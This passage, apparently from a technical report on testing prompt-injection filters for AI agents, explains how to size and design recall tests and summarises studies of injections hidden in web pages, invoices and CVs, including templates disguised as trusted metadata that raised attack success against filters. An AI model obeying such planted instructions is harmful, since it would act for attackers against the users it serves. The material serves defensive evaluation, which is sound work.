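Here τ is the required Λ, N_max is the largest number of trials the tester can run, and r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and only a twofold shift in the odds required, p_min is about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. If the invoice firm can plant 5,000 injections and wants a tenfold shift, its p_min is about 0.09%, so it can test a claim of 99.9% recall but not one of 99.99%.

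This limit depends on which failure rates the test must distinguish. In Kaur's examples, the test must distinguish a failure rate from half that rate. A firm that only wants to distinguish a filter that misses 0.1% of injections from one that misses practically none needs about half as many trials. Kaur doesn't claim that the mathematics is new, and traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical trials in which nothing went wrong.

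By the same arithmetic, a single miss can be evidence in a filter's favour. In 520 trials, a filter that misses 1% of injections should produce about five misses, and one that misses 0.5% should produce two or three. The better filter is therefore about seven times as likely to produce exactly one miss. This is another reason to prefer a plan that tolerates a few misses when the firm has the resources for one.

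Kaur then audits eight published test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 items needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model fails 0.5% of the time and another 1%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%, depending on the suite. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. A firm that compares two good filters on a few hundred injections would therefore do little better than chance at picking the better one.

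The audit covers only size. Kaur assumes the same failure rates for every suite, but two of the eight measure something else. One counts needless refusals, and the other is a multiple-choice quiz.

### A thousand variants of forty templates

Everything so far assumes that trials are independent, but planted injections seldom are. Writing 1,000 different injections is slow, so the firm is more likely to write 40 templates and have a language model produce 25 variants of each, with new names, amounts and wording. The filter will probably catch all 25 variants of a template it recognises and may miss most variants of one it doesn't.

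Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two variants of one template are no more likely to share a result than variants of different templates, and 1 if all variants of a template always share the same fate. With m variants per template, the variance of the measured miss rate grows by the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing 1,000 by 3.4 gives an effective sample size of 294, slightly too few for the zero-miss plan.

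Putting 294 into the formula for independent trials is not justified, because the design effect corrects only the variance, and the firm needs the probability of no misses, which depends on the whole distribution. It is also unclear how to handle any misses, since three in 1,000 would become 0.9 of a miss in 294, and the Clopper–Pearson bound requires whole numbers.

A beta-binomial model deals with the clustering directly. It gives each template its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose average is p and whose spread depends on ρ. The probability that the filter catches all m variants of one template is then

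B(α, β + m) / B(α, β), with α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

where B is the beta function. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this formula for repeated attempts at a single problem. For 40 unrelated templates, the firm raises the result to the 40th power. The table compares the two methods for a filter with a recall of exactly 99%.

| Correlation | Effective sample | Chance of no miss, reduced sample size | Chance of no miss, beta-binomial |
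|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 294 | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 77 | 46% | 22% |
| 1 | 40 | 67% | 67% |

The methods agree at the extremes of correlation but differ several-fold at a correlation of 0.1, where the shortcut is too pessimistic. After 1,000 variants without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.30% if the firm ignores the clustering, 0.61% with the beta-binomial and 1.01% with the shortcut of reducing the sample size. Using the shortcut's figure, the firm would reject a filter that had met its requirement. Kaur recommends reporting both the Clopper–Pearson bound for the actual counts and a bound from a model of the clustering.

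A test without misses contains no information about ρ. Zhang and colleagues handle clustering by resampling their 90 cases 10,000 times, keeping all the attacks from one case together. This is sensible when some attacks succeed, but if none do, every resample also has none, and the interval again shrinks to a point. The firm has to estimate ρ another way, for example by running a weaker filter on the same templates and measuring how its misses cluster, or assume a high value.

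The correlation within a cluster can be high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.896 across 30 models, which gives a design effect of about 40 and leaves the equivalent of roughly 130 independent questions. Small correlations also matter when the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the questions of a general-knowledge benchmark into 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. Telling one pair of models apart takes 432 questions if the questions are treated as independent and 13,621 once the grouping is accounted for, which implies a correlation of less than 0.04.

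Running the same attack on several models also creates clusters. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that checks an agent's proposed changes to a computer network against approval records. The gate let no unsafe action through in 240 attacks, and the paper gives an upper bound of 1.58% for the rate of unsafe actions. But the 240 attacks were 80 scenarios, each run on three models. If the three runs of a scenario always came out alike, the same method would give an upper bound of 4.6%.

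The firm must also decide whether it is counting documents or runs, because a filter built on a language model may give different results each time it runs on the same document. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports problems with 4 of 328 prompts, although the model had answered each prompt five times. The failure rate per answer can't be calculated from those figures.

The firm can fix this by adding templates, because extra variants soon stop helping. At a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 1,000 variants of each of its 40 templates, or 40,000 documents, to reduce the chance that a filter with a 99% catch rate misses nothing to 5%. It could achieve the same with 299 unrelated injections. When an attacker adapts each attempt to the last one, the attempts are so closely linked that the whole campaign counts as one trial, which a later section covers.

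### What the planted injections represent

The firm can draw its invoices at random from real traffic, so the result extends to other invoices of the same kind. It can't sample the injections this way because somebody wrote them for the test, so the bound applies to injections that the same writers would produce by the same method. Applying the bound to a real attacker's injections requires a further assumption, however large the sample.

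Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that contains nearly all real traffic. The test could then find no failures even though the real failure rate is nearly 100%. Kaur also compared two popular test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Measured by word overlap, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. But those queries were ordinary, and the test prompts may well be closer to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would settle the matter.

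The mix of injections also matters, because a filter with high overall recall can still be weaker against one kind. Suppose the firm plants five kinds in equal numbers, and the filter catches everything except 5% of one kind. Its overall recall is 99%, but an attacker who finds that kind gets through one time in twenty. To show 99% recall on each kind, the firm needs 299 injections of each, or 1,495 in all. A filter with 99.9% recall on every kind would then pass all five tests only 22% of the time, so the firm would do better to use the 628 plan for each kind or test fewer kinds separately.

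Public benchmarks offer ready-made injections, and many filters now score almost perfectly on them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a filter they call a Sanitizer, a language model that receives the user's task and rewrites each tool result without the suspicious parts. Their detailed results for a GPT-4o agent fall slightly short of the perfect security on four benchmarks that they claim in the abstract.

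| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.69% | 0.00% |
| τ-bench, with added data theft | 56.09% | 0.00% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.30% | 0.30% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 3.80% | 0.00% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.75% | 16.33% |

Two of these benchmarks measure little. In InjecAgent, the undefended agent ignores more than nine attacks in ten. Agent Security Bench forces the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counts any use of them, even a harmless one, as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. They attribute the Sanitizer's 16.33% to the same scoring. That is plausible, but it means the figure isn't evidence for or against the filter.

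AgentDojo is the more serious test, and attack success against the Sanitizer there was zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then wrote seven new attack templates that present the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy. In AgentDojo's simulated Slack tasks, these templates raised attack success from 0% to 12.5% against the Sanitizer and from 8% to 72% against PromptArmor. An attacker that also adapted to the defence raised attack success against the Sanitizer to 30%.

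So two filters that looked nearly equal on the standard attacks were about 60 percentage points apart on the new ones. The standard benchmark was saturated, meaning that filters scored so well on it that their scores no longer separated good filters from bad. Adding more standard attacks, however many, would not have revealed the difference.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also report that the Sanitizer detects 99.53% of attacks with no false positives. Whether this meets a firm's 99% requirement depends on the sample. At that observed recall, a test needs roughly 1,000 independent attacks to put the lower bound on recall above 99%, and AgentDojo's attacks are far from independent.

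### What a held-out set must be independent of

A filter built on a language model can do well on a benchmark because the model's training data, which includes text from the web, contained the benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested for this by running the Sanitizer on older models, including a version of Llama whose training data ended six months before AgentDojo came out. Attack success stayed close to zero, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The benchmark is still a weak test, however, since they also note that many of the injections are easy to spot by their special tags and formatting.

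The builders of a filter can know the benchmark too. SPILLWAY, for example, has a rule for AgentDojo's injection wrapper. Lim and colleagues report no successful attack in 2,847 runs, each pairing a user task with an injection, and calculate an upper bound of 0.1% on attack success, "with pairs treated as independent". But the runs repeat the same 949 pairs on three models, and the 560 pairs set in an office combine just 14 attacker's goals with 40 user tasks. All 2,847 runs also use the wrapper that the rule targets, so they amount to a single observation of whether the rule works.

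Their other experiments show how much depends on which attacks the builders have seen. An earlier version let through about 1% of 389 attacks that an optimisation program had tuned against a different defence. Lim and colleagues wrote new rules, using four of those attacks as examples, and the final version stopped all 389. They then tested it on two sets of 144 pairs that they hadn't used to write the rules. Two attacks succeeded in one set, which gives an upper bound of 4.3%, compared with 0.8% for the 389 pairs that had helped to shape the rules. None succeeded in the other set, but half of its 36 injection texts were the standard template again. Both sets came from the same release as the original attacks, so they tested the filter on new texts from a familiar source. The check on destinations was also switched on, so the filter alone may have missed more.

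The firm should therefore split the training and test data by template, and preferably by source, so that no author, attack program or published collection contributes to both. If it only keeps individual documents apart, 20 variants of a template could go into the training data and 5 into the test, and the filter would be tested on variants of injections it was trained on. A filter like DataFilter, which learned from instructions introduced by "ignore" phrases and fake answers, should be tested on injections that use neither.

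The firm should also keep the test documents separate from the training documents. If every training injection sits at the end of an email, the filter may have learned to treat the last paragraph as suspect, and it would score well on a test that puts injections in the same place. The firm should choose the positions of the test injections at random, or by a rule the filter's builders don't know.

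The test set must also be independent of every choice made while developing the filter. A vendor who tries ten thresholds on the test injections and keeps the best one has fitted the filter to the test, even without training on any of them. If the firm tells the vendor which injections got through, those injections and similar ones become development data, and the next version must be tested on new ones. People who didn't build the filter should write the final test set, and the vendor should learn only whether the filter passed.

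## How can recall be measured when real injections are rare?

A test on planted injections covers only the attacks that somebody thought to write. To avoid this limit, the firm could look for real injections in its agent's ordinary traffic and count how many the filter removes. But real injections are so rare that a random sample of any practical size may not include one.

### Eight pages in a million

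Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a trained detector on all of them would have been impractical, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the 27,860 matches, because tutorials, news articles and source code often quote such phrases harmlessly. Of these matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages belonging to 285 hosts.

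That is about 8 pages in a million. The zero-miss plan for 99% recall needs 299 injections, so the firm would have to sample

299 / 0.00000806 ≈ 37 million pages

At a minute per page, reading them would take one person about 300 years of full-time work.

A general formula shows why so much of this work is wasted. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that if recall is R and prevalence is ε, a random sample of N documents estimates recall with a variance of about

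R(1 − R) / (Nε)

Nε is the number of injections the firm can expect to find in the sample. The clean documents take just as much work to read and add nothing to the precision of the recall estimate. In an example from legal document review, Yang, Lewis and Frieder's *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) shows that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents, which means reading 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. At the prevalence of injections found in Common Crawl, finding 385 would mean reading 48 million documents.

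The firm would not get 299 independent cases even from 37 million pages, because the study found an average of 34 affected pages per host, often with the same text. The entire search found injections on only 285 hosts.

Other kinds of traffic may contain more injections. If 0.3% of CVs contain one, as in the recruitment firm's example, finding 299 injections would take about 100,000 CVs. The firm receives 10,000 a year, so collecting that many would take about ten years.

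### What the count leaves out

The figure of 8 per million is a lower bound. The search treated a page as clean if it matched none of the phrases, so it missed injections in other languages, in disguised wording or in images. It also missed pages that show an injection only to AI agents and serve harmless text to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues say the number of injections they missed is an open question. If the true prevalence were ten times higher, the firm would still have to read 3.7 million pages.

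The search method also affects what kinds of injections are found. Khodayari and colleagues added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They grouped these into 363 templates and found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, while 144 appear only once. A filter that recognised only those 54 templates would have 95% recall on this collection. But a search for known phrases will find similar texts, and 99% of the injections directly tell the model to do a different task. Real injections could be much more varied than those in this collection.

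Many real injections are also fairly harmless. Website operators wrote about 81% of the Common Crawl injections, often to stop AI companies from reusing their content or to expose automated visitors. In the combined collection, 48 injections promoted a job candidate and only 13, on ten pages, tried to extract secrets or a model's hidden instructions. If the firm cares only about that kind of theft, it would have to sample at least 36 billion pages, 30 times as many as the study searched, to find 299 cases.

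Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow these injections. They asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. Small models followed 8% of the injections when they received the page as plain text. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML and 0.2% for the server's raw response. The last two rates make the models look more resistant than they are, because the models failed to give a usable answer in 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the raw ones, mostly because the input was too long.

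Overall, the models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. At that rate, an agent with no filter would follow an injection about once in 8 million pages. This figure is rough, because the trials weighted rare and common injections equally and the models had no tools to misuse. Still, it means months without an incident are no evidence that a filter works.

### Checking what the filter let through

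Lawyers face a similar problem. In a lawsuit, a company may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions, so it uses software to choose which ones people should read. To estimate how many relevant documents the software has missed, the lawyers read a random sample of the ones it left out. This is an elusion test. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define the two relevant quantities as

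elusion = FN / (FN + TN)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

where TP is the number of relevant documents the review found, FN the number it missed, and TN the number of irrelevant documents it correctly left out. Since FN appears in both formulas, an upper limit on elusion gives a lower limit on recall.

ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a blog post from an association of electronic-evidence specialists, explains why elusion tests are popular. When relevant documents are rare, estimating recall from a random sample of the whole collection takes too much reading. An elusion test takes less, because the review has already found many of the relevant documents and lawyers only have to estimate how many are left.

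For a filter, elusion is the share of passed documents that still contain an effective injection. Suppose the firm's agent reads a million documents and the filter edits 1,000 of them. People check all 1,000 and confirm that the filter removed a real injection from 900 and made false removals in the other 100. The firm then draws 3,000 of the 999,000 passed documents at random, and none contains an injection.

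By the same confidence bound as for planted injections, elusion is below 0.0998% with 95% confidence. That sounds excellent, but 0.0998% of 999,000 documents is 997, so the filter may have missed up to about 1,000 injections. The firm can then be confident only that

recall ≥ 900 / (900 + 997) ≈ 47%

To show a higher recall, the firm has to check far more documents. If T is the number of injections removed, M the number of documents passed and R the required recall, the number of checks needed with no bad document found is about

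n ≈ 3 · M · R / (T · (1 − R))

The table applies this to the firm's 900 injections. The last column gives the chance that the test finds no bad documents when the filter is very good, with a true recall of 99%.

| Recall to be shown | Misses allowed | Clean checks needed | Chance that a 99% filter passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 3,300 | 97% |
| 80% | 225 | 13,300 | 89% |
| 90% | 100 | 29,900 | 76% |
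| 95% | 47 | 63,200 | 56% |

Showing a recall of 99% would take about 260,000 checks, or a quarter of everything the filter passed.

In a small sample, a single missed injection also changes the result considerably. If the firm finds one in its sample of 3,000, the best estimate is that the filter missed 333 in total. The estimated recall is then 73%, and its lower bound drops from 47% to 36%. With 63,200 checks, one missed injection lowers the bound only from 95% to 92%.

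Low elusion is weak evidence that a filter works, because elusion is low whenever injections are rare. If 8 documents in a million contain an injection, a filter that removes nothing has an elusion of 0.0008%, and a sample of 3,000 passed documents would contain no injections 98% of the time. The firm should therefore always convert elusion into recall. If the filter has removed only a handful of real injections, the lower bound on recall will correctly be close to zero.

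The sample sizes lawyers usually use are unsuitable for measuring recall when injections are rare. Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" in legal practice on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. In a million documents, that margin is 20,000 documents, which could exceed the number of real injections.

### The people who read the sample

An elusion test also relies on reviewers to recognise the injections the filter missed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists several ways legal reviews go wrong, including bias among reviewers who know that every document they see has already been judged irrelevant. A reviewer who has just read 2,000 clean emails will probably read the next one less carefully.

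The firm can reduce this bias by mixing in documents with known injections without telling the reviewers which they are. This also shows what share of injections the reviewers catch. If they catch 80%, the firm must divide the required number of checks by 0.8, so 63,200 becomes 79,000. As when calibrating a model judge, the known injections should resemble those the filter misses.

Reviewers also need to examine the input the agent model receives, because they would miss most injections if they looked only at the displayed page. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of their injections were invisible to a person viewing the page in a browser. Most were in places that browsers don't display, such as comments in the page's code, and others were in tiny or low-contrast text.

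Documents that the filter edited also need checking, because a filter can delete one injection from a page and leave another in place. A detector's elusion covers only the documents it didn't flag. In the example, people read all 1,000 edited documents, so they would have counted every injection that survived there. If the firm can't have people read them all, it has to sample the edited documents as well and add the estimated number of misses.

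### Sampling the suspicious documents first

Most of the 63,200 checks would be on documents that nobody suspects, such as delivery notices and meeting invitations. It seems more sensible to run a separate detector over the passed documents and concentrate the checks on those with the highest suspicion scores. The firm can still get an unbiased estimate this way if it knows each document's probability of entering the sample.

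Let π_i be that probability for document i, and let y_i be 1 if the document contains an injection and 0 if it doesn't. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of misses is

Σ y_i / π_i

summed over the documents in the sample. An injection in a document with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten. It enters one sample in ten on average, so across many samples it counts as one, as it should.

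Suppose the filter has missed 100 injections. The detector puts 95 of them among its 10,000 most suspicious documents and gives the other 5 low scores. The firm checks 1,000 of the suspicious documents and 2,000 of the remaining 989,000. Each injection it finds counts as 10 in the suspicious group and as about 495 in the rest. If documents enter the sample independently, the variance of the estimate is

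Σ (1 − π_i) / π_i

summed over all 100 missed injections. The standard error (the square root of the variance) is 58. For a plain random sample of 3,000, it is 182. The firm gets an estimate about three times as precise for the same amount of reading, though the 5 injections with low scores account for three quarters of the variance that remains.

### Letting the sample adapt

The firm may not know beforehand how far to trust the scores. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) presents OASIS, a method that learns this during sampling. They developed it for entity resolution, the task of finding records in two databases that refer to the same thing, such as one product in two shops' catalogues. True matches are also rare in that task, sometimes fewer than one in 3,000 pairs.

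OASIS uses adaptive importance sampling. It first sorts the items into groups, typically 30 to 60, with similar scores and uses the scores to estimate the share of positives in each group. It then picks a group and draws a random item from it for a person to label. OASIS uses the label to update the estimate for that group and recalculates which groups to sample next. It corrects for the uneven sampling by giving each item the weight p/q, where p is the item's probability under plain random sampling and q is the probability OASIS actually used.

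The most efficient q depends on what the firm wants to estimate. For recall, the formula in the 2017 paper reduces to

q ∝ p · R · √h for documents the filter passed

q ∝ p · (1 − R) · √h for documents from which it removed something

where h is the probability that the document contained an injection and R is the recall. If recall is 90%, a passed document gets nine times the weight of an edited one with the same h. A document that is 100 times as likely to contain an injection gets ten times the weight.

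In tests on record-matching data, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods for the same accuracy. Plain random sampling often gave no estimate until it had used much of the labeling budget, because it hadn't yet found a match. When matches and non-matches were about equally common, the methods performed similarly.

These results may not carry over fully to injections. The rarest matches in the tests were about one in 3,400 pairs, while the Common Crawl figure is one page in 124,000. An attacker can also try different wordings on a detector and keep one that it classifies as harmless, whereas nobody writes a product description to get a low matching score.

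### Misses that every score rates as clean

In the example with 100 missed injections, the firm would typically find nine or ten in the suspicious group and none in the rest. It would estimate about 95 misses and a recall of 90%, which is close to the truth.

Now suppose the low-scoring documents contain 1,000 injections of a new kind that the detector doesn't recognise. There is a 13% chance that the firm's 2,000 checks there would find none of them, in which case the firm would still estimate recall at 90% when it was actually 45%.

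The lower bound on recall shows how little the scores help with this. After 2,000 clean checks, the low-scoring documents could still contain up to 1,480 injections. Even if the estimate of 95 for the suspicious group is exactly right, the firm can be confident only of

900 / (900 + 95 + 1,480) ≈ 36%

This guarantee is lower than the 47% from 3,000 plain random checks, because sampling by score moved 1,000 checks from the low-scoring documents to the suspicious ones. But the change made the estimate more precise.

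Adaptive sampling can make this worse. If OASIS estimated that a group contained no positives, its formula would never sample that group again. Marchant and Rubinstein therefore replace a small share of the draws with plain random ones, so that every item keeps some chance of selection. This ensures that the estimate eventually converges on the true value, but convergence can take a long time. In their experiments the random share was 0.1%, or three draws in 3,000. If 1,000 injections were in groups that the method had estimated to contain none, those three draws would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding one. If they did find one, the weighting would add 333,000 to the estimated number of misses.

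The 2020 paper extends the method to many other performance measures and gives a formula for confidence regions, which Marchant and Rubinstein describe as approximate and valid only for large samples. The formula calculates uncertainty from the labels collected so far, so if no injection has been found among the low-scoring documents, they add nothing to the calculated uncertainty.

Another approach skips the labelling. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of relevant documents left in a legal collection by adding up the probabilities that a model assigns to the unread ones. If the detector gave each of the 999,000 passed documents a 0.01% probability of containing an injection, the estimate would be 100 misses. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 10,000 documents with that score contains an injection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such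 assumptions rarely hold exactly. If the true share were 1 in 1,000, there would be about 1,000 misses, and to rule this out the firm would need some 3,000 random checks, which is the elusion test it was trying to avoid.

The firm should therefore decide on the guarantee it needs and set aside enough random checks to support it. It can use the rest of its budget to check suspicious documents, which will produce more examples of what the filter misses. The suspicion scores should come from a detector that works differently from the filter, since the filter has already classified the documents with missed injections as clean.

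### Estimating the total from two filters

A firm can try to estimate recall by using capture–recapture with two filters, without reading any of the documents that both of them passed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a pond. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

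Suppose filter A finds 900 real injections in the firm's million documents and filter B finds 800. They have 780 in common. Filter A has therefore found 780 of B's 800, or 97.5%. If A is equally good at finding the injections that B missed, its 900 are 97.5% of the total, which gives

900 × 800 / 780 ≈ 923

Together the filters have found 920 different injections, so the estimate implies that only about 3 have escaped both. Without doing any random checks, the firm would conclude that A has a recall of 97.5%.

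The calculation assumes that the filters' misses are independent, meaning that an injection A misses is no harder for B to find than any other. Suppose the documents also contain 1,000 false refund claims that neither filter can recognise. The true total is then 1,923, and A's recall is 47%. The three counts are still 900, 800 and 780, so they give the same estimate of 923 and can't be used to detect the error.

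The estimate can be too low even if each filter catches some injections of every kind. For example, two filters might each remove 80% of direct demands but only 30% of false claims, roughly like the one Zhang and colleagues tested. In this example, the traffic contains 500 injections of each kind, and the filters' misses are independent within each kind.

| | Direct demands | False claims | Total |
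|---|---|---|---|
| Real injections | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found by filter A | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| Found by filter B | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| Found by both | 320 | 45 | 365 |

Capture–recapture gives 550 × 550 / 365, or 829 injections instead of 1,000. The overlap is large because both filters find the same easy injections. If a_i and b_i are the probabilities that A and B find injection i, the expected overlap among N injections is

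N · (ā · b̄ + cov(a, b))

where ā and b̄ are the average recalls and cov(a, b) is the covariance, which is positive when the filters find the same injections easy. The estimate is right on average only if the covariance is zero. In this example the firm could correct the error by making a separate estimate for each kind, but it can't do that for kinds of injection it doesn't know about.

The estimate can also be too high if one filter specialises in commands and the other in false claims, because they will have few finds in common. In an extreme case, the Common Crawl study's three sources found 9,676, 1,868 and 178 pages, which add up to exactly the 11,722 pages in the combined collection. No page appeared in more than one source, so capture–recapture would require dividing by zero. The sources probably didn't overlap because Common Crawl mostly follows links, while Censys and Shodan scan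 internet addresses. All three searches also relied on the same list of phrases, so even a large overlap would have given no information about injections worded differently.

A third filter helps only partly. With three sets of finds, a statistician can model how each pair of filters' results depend on each other, but estimating how many injections all three miss still requires an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

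Most filters probably miss some of the same injections, because their builders learn from the same published attacks and often start from similar language models. The firm should therefore treat a capture–recapture estimate of recall as optimistic. A second filter is more useful for proving that the first isn't good enough. Filter A caught 900 real injections and filter B found 20 that A missed, so A's recall on this traffic is at most 900/920, or 97.8%, even if the two filters tend to miss the same injections. If the firm requires 99%, it can reject A without reviewing a random sample of documents.

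### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

The same assumption of independence causes trouble when a firm runs two filters one after the other. If each misses 10% of injections, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is

share missed by both = m_A · m_B + cov(A misses, B misses)

where m_A and m_B are the miss rates of the two filters. With two rates of 10%, the share that gets past both could be anything from 0 to 10%.

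Suppose 5% of injections are of a kind that neither filter recognises. Each filter misses 5.3% of the rest, which brings its overall miss rate to 10%. Even if their misses among the rest are independent, the two filters together miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

This is more than five times the 1% you get by multiplying the two filters' rates. A third filter with the same blind spot would lower the figure only to about 5.0%, while multiplying the three rates would give 0.1%.

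The order of the filters matters too, because the second one reads what the first one leaves. Suppose the first filter deletes the phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions but leaves the request that follows. If the second filter relies on that phrase to recognise injections, it may let through a request it would have caught in the original document. Its miss rate on original documents then can't be used to estimate its miss rate as a second layer.

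The firm should test the two filters together by planting injections in documents, running each document through both filters and checking the final output. This takes as many injections as testing a single filter. Showing 90% recall for each filter separately does not establish 99% recall for the pair.

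## When may the testing stop?

The invoice firm planned to stop testing after planting 299 injections, and to accept the filter if it removed them all. Testers rarely work this way. They watch the results come in and are tempted to keep testing until the results look good.

A filter that misses exactly 1% of injections passes the 299 test 5% of the time. Suppose the firm lets the vendor try again with 299 fresh injections after every failure. The chance that this filter passes at least one of ten tests is

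1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The filter is the same each time, and the test it finally passes looks just like a valid one.

Extending a single test has the same effect. A firm that keeps planting injections until the filter catches 299 in a row will eventually accept any filter that sometimes works. If the filter misses 1% of injections, this takes about 1,900 injections on average. A more careful firm might recalculate the Clopper–Pearson bound as it goes, and accept at 299 injections with no misses, 473 with one or 628 with two. If it stopped there, it would accept the 1% filter 9.3% of the time. If it kept extending the test in this way, it would eventually accept the filter. The 95% in a confidence bound describes the whole procedure, including the rule for stopping, so changing the rule changes the percentage.

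If the firm wants to allow ten attempts, it can divide the 5% chance of a wrong acceptance equally among them. Each test then has to keep that chance to 0.5%, so the filter must catch 528 injections without a miss instead of 299.

### Lawyers who sample until they find nothing

Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in legal document review that has the same fault. Lawyers review documents until they seem to have found most of the relevant ones, then run an elusion test, which checks a sample of the rest. If the sample contains no relevant document, they stop, a rule known as accept on zero. If it does contain one, they use the sample to train their software, continue the review and later draw another sample. The review is then most likely to end when a sample happens to understate how many relevant documents remain.

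To see the bias, suppose every document in a large collection is relevant and the lawyers want to find half. They draw ten at random before the review starts and stop once it has reached five of them. On average, they will have reviewed only 5/11 of the collection, or about 45%.

Dimm adds in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* that accept on zero is a poor test even when lawyers use it only once. If the test is set to reject recall below 70%, a review needs recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail. One doubtful document can also decide the result, which gives reviewers a reason to call that document irrelevant.

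Dimm's alternative has up to five stages, each of which can end in acceptance or rejection. The version below is for a recall of around 90%, with injections in place of relevant documents.

| Injections tested so far | Reject if the filter caught | Accept if the filter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 or fewer | 25 |
| 50 | 43 or fewer | 49 or more |
| 100 | 88 or fewer | 94 or more |
| 200 | 181 or fewer | 183 or more |
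| 400 | 360 or fewer | 361 or more |

Dimm chose the limits so that the whole procedure has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a filter with recall below 85%, and at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting one with recall above 95%. Testing a filter with 95% recall takes 93 injections on average, and testing one with 80% recall takes 41. The test takes longest when the recall is close to 90%, and a filter at exactly 90% has about an even chance of passing.

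### Setting a filter's threshold from one sample

Lewis and colleagues proposed two rules that avoid the bias by setting in advance how many sampled documents the review must reach. Both start with a random sample of r relevant documents, which people label before the review begins. The review then comes across these documents one by one.

The first rule is the Quantile Point Estimate Threshold, or QPET. For a recall target t, the lawyers calculate

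h = (r − 1)t + 1

They round h up to a whole number and stop when the review reaches the sampled document with that number. With ten sampled documents and a target of 80%, h is 8.2, so they stop at the ninth. If they stopped at the eighth because eight out of ten is 80%, the true recall would be below the target in 68% of cases. QPET reduces this to 38%, which is still too high for an acceptance test.

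The second rule, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound or QBCB, adds a confidence level. The lawyers stop at the j-th sampled document, where j is the smallest whole number for which

Σ (k = 0 to j − 1) C(r, k) · t^k · (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95

The sum is the probability that fewer than j of the r sampled documents are among the first 80% of all relevant documents, in the order the review finds them. If the sum is at least 95%, then once the review reaches the j-th sampled document, we can be 95% confident that it has found at least 80% of the relevant documents. With 14 sampled documents, the review has to reach all 14. With 50 it can stop at the 45th, and with 457 at the 380th.

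A firm could use QBCB to set the threshold of a filter that gives text a suspicion score and deletes whatever scores above the threshold, as PISanitizer does. Lowering the threshold corresponds to continuing the review:

1. The firm plants 1,000 independent injections and records the highest threshold at which the filter removes each one.
2. It ranks the injections by this number, from highest to lowest.
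3. For a recall of 99% at 95% confidence, the formula gives j = 996, so the firm sets the threshold just low enough to remove the 996th injection.
4. It runs the filter at this threshold on clean documents and rejects it if there are too many false removals.

If the threshold were chosen to remove 990 of the 1,000, the true recall would be below 99% about 58% of the time.

The firm can consider every possible threshold without weakening the guarantee, unlike a vendor who picks the best of ten thresholds on the test data. This works because the thresholds are nested, meaning that a lower one catches everything a higher one catches. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) derives similar guarantees for nested families of search rules, provided that the family and the audit rule are fixed before anyone looks at the labels. A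 filter may break the nesting, for example if deleting more text joins the pieces of a scattered instruction. The firm should then record the highest threshold below which the filter always removes the injection.

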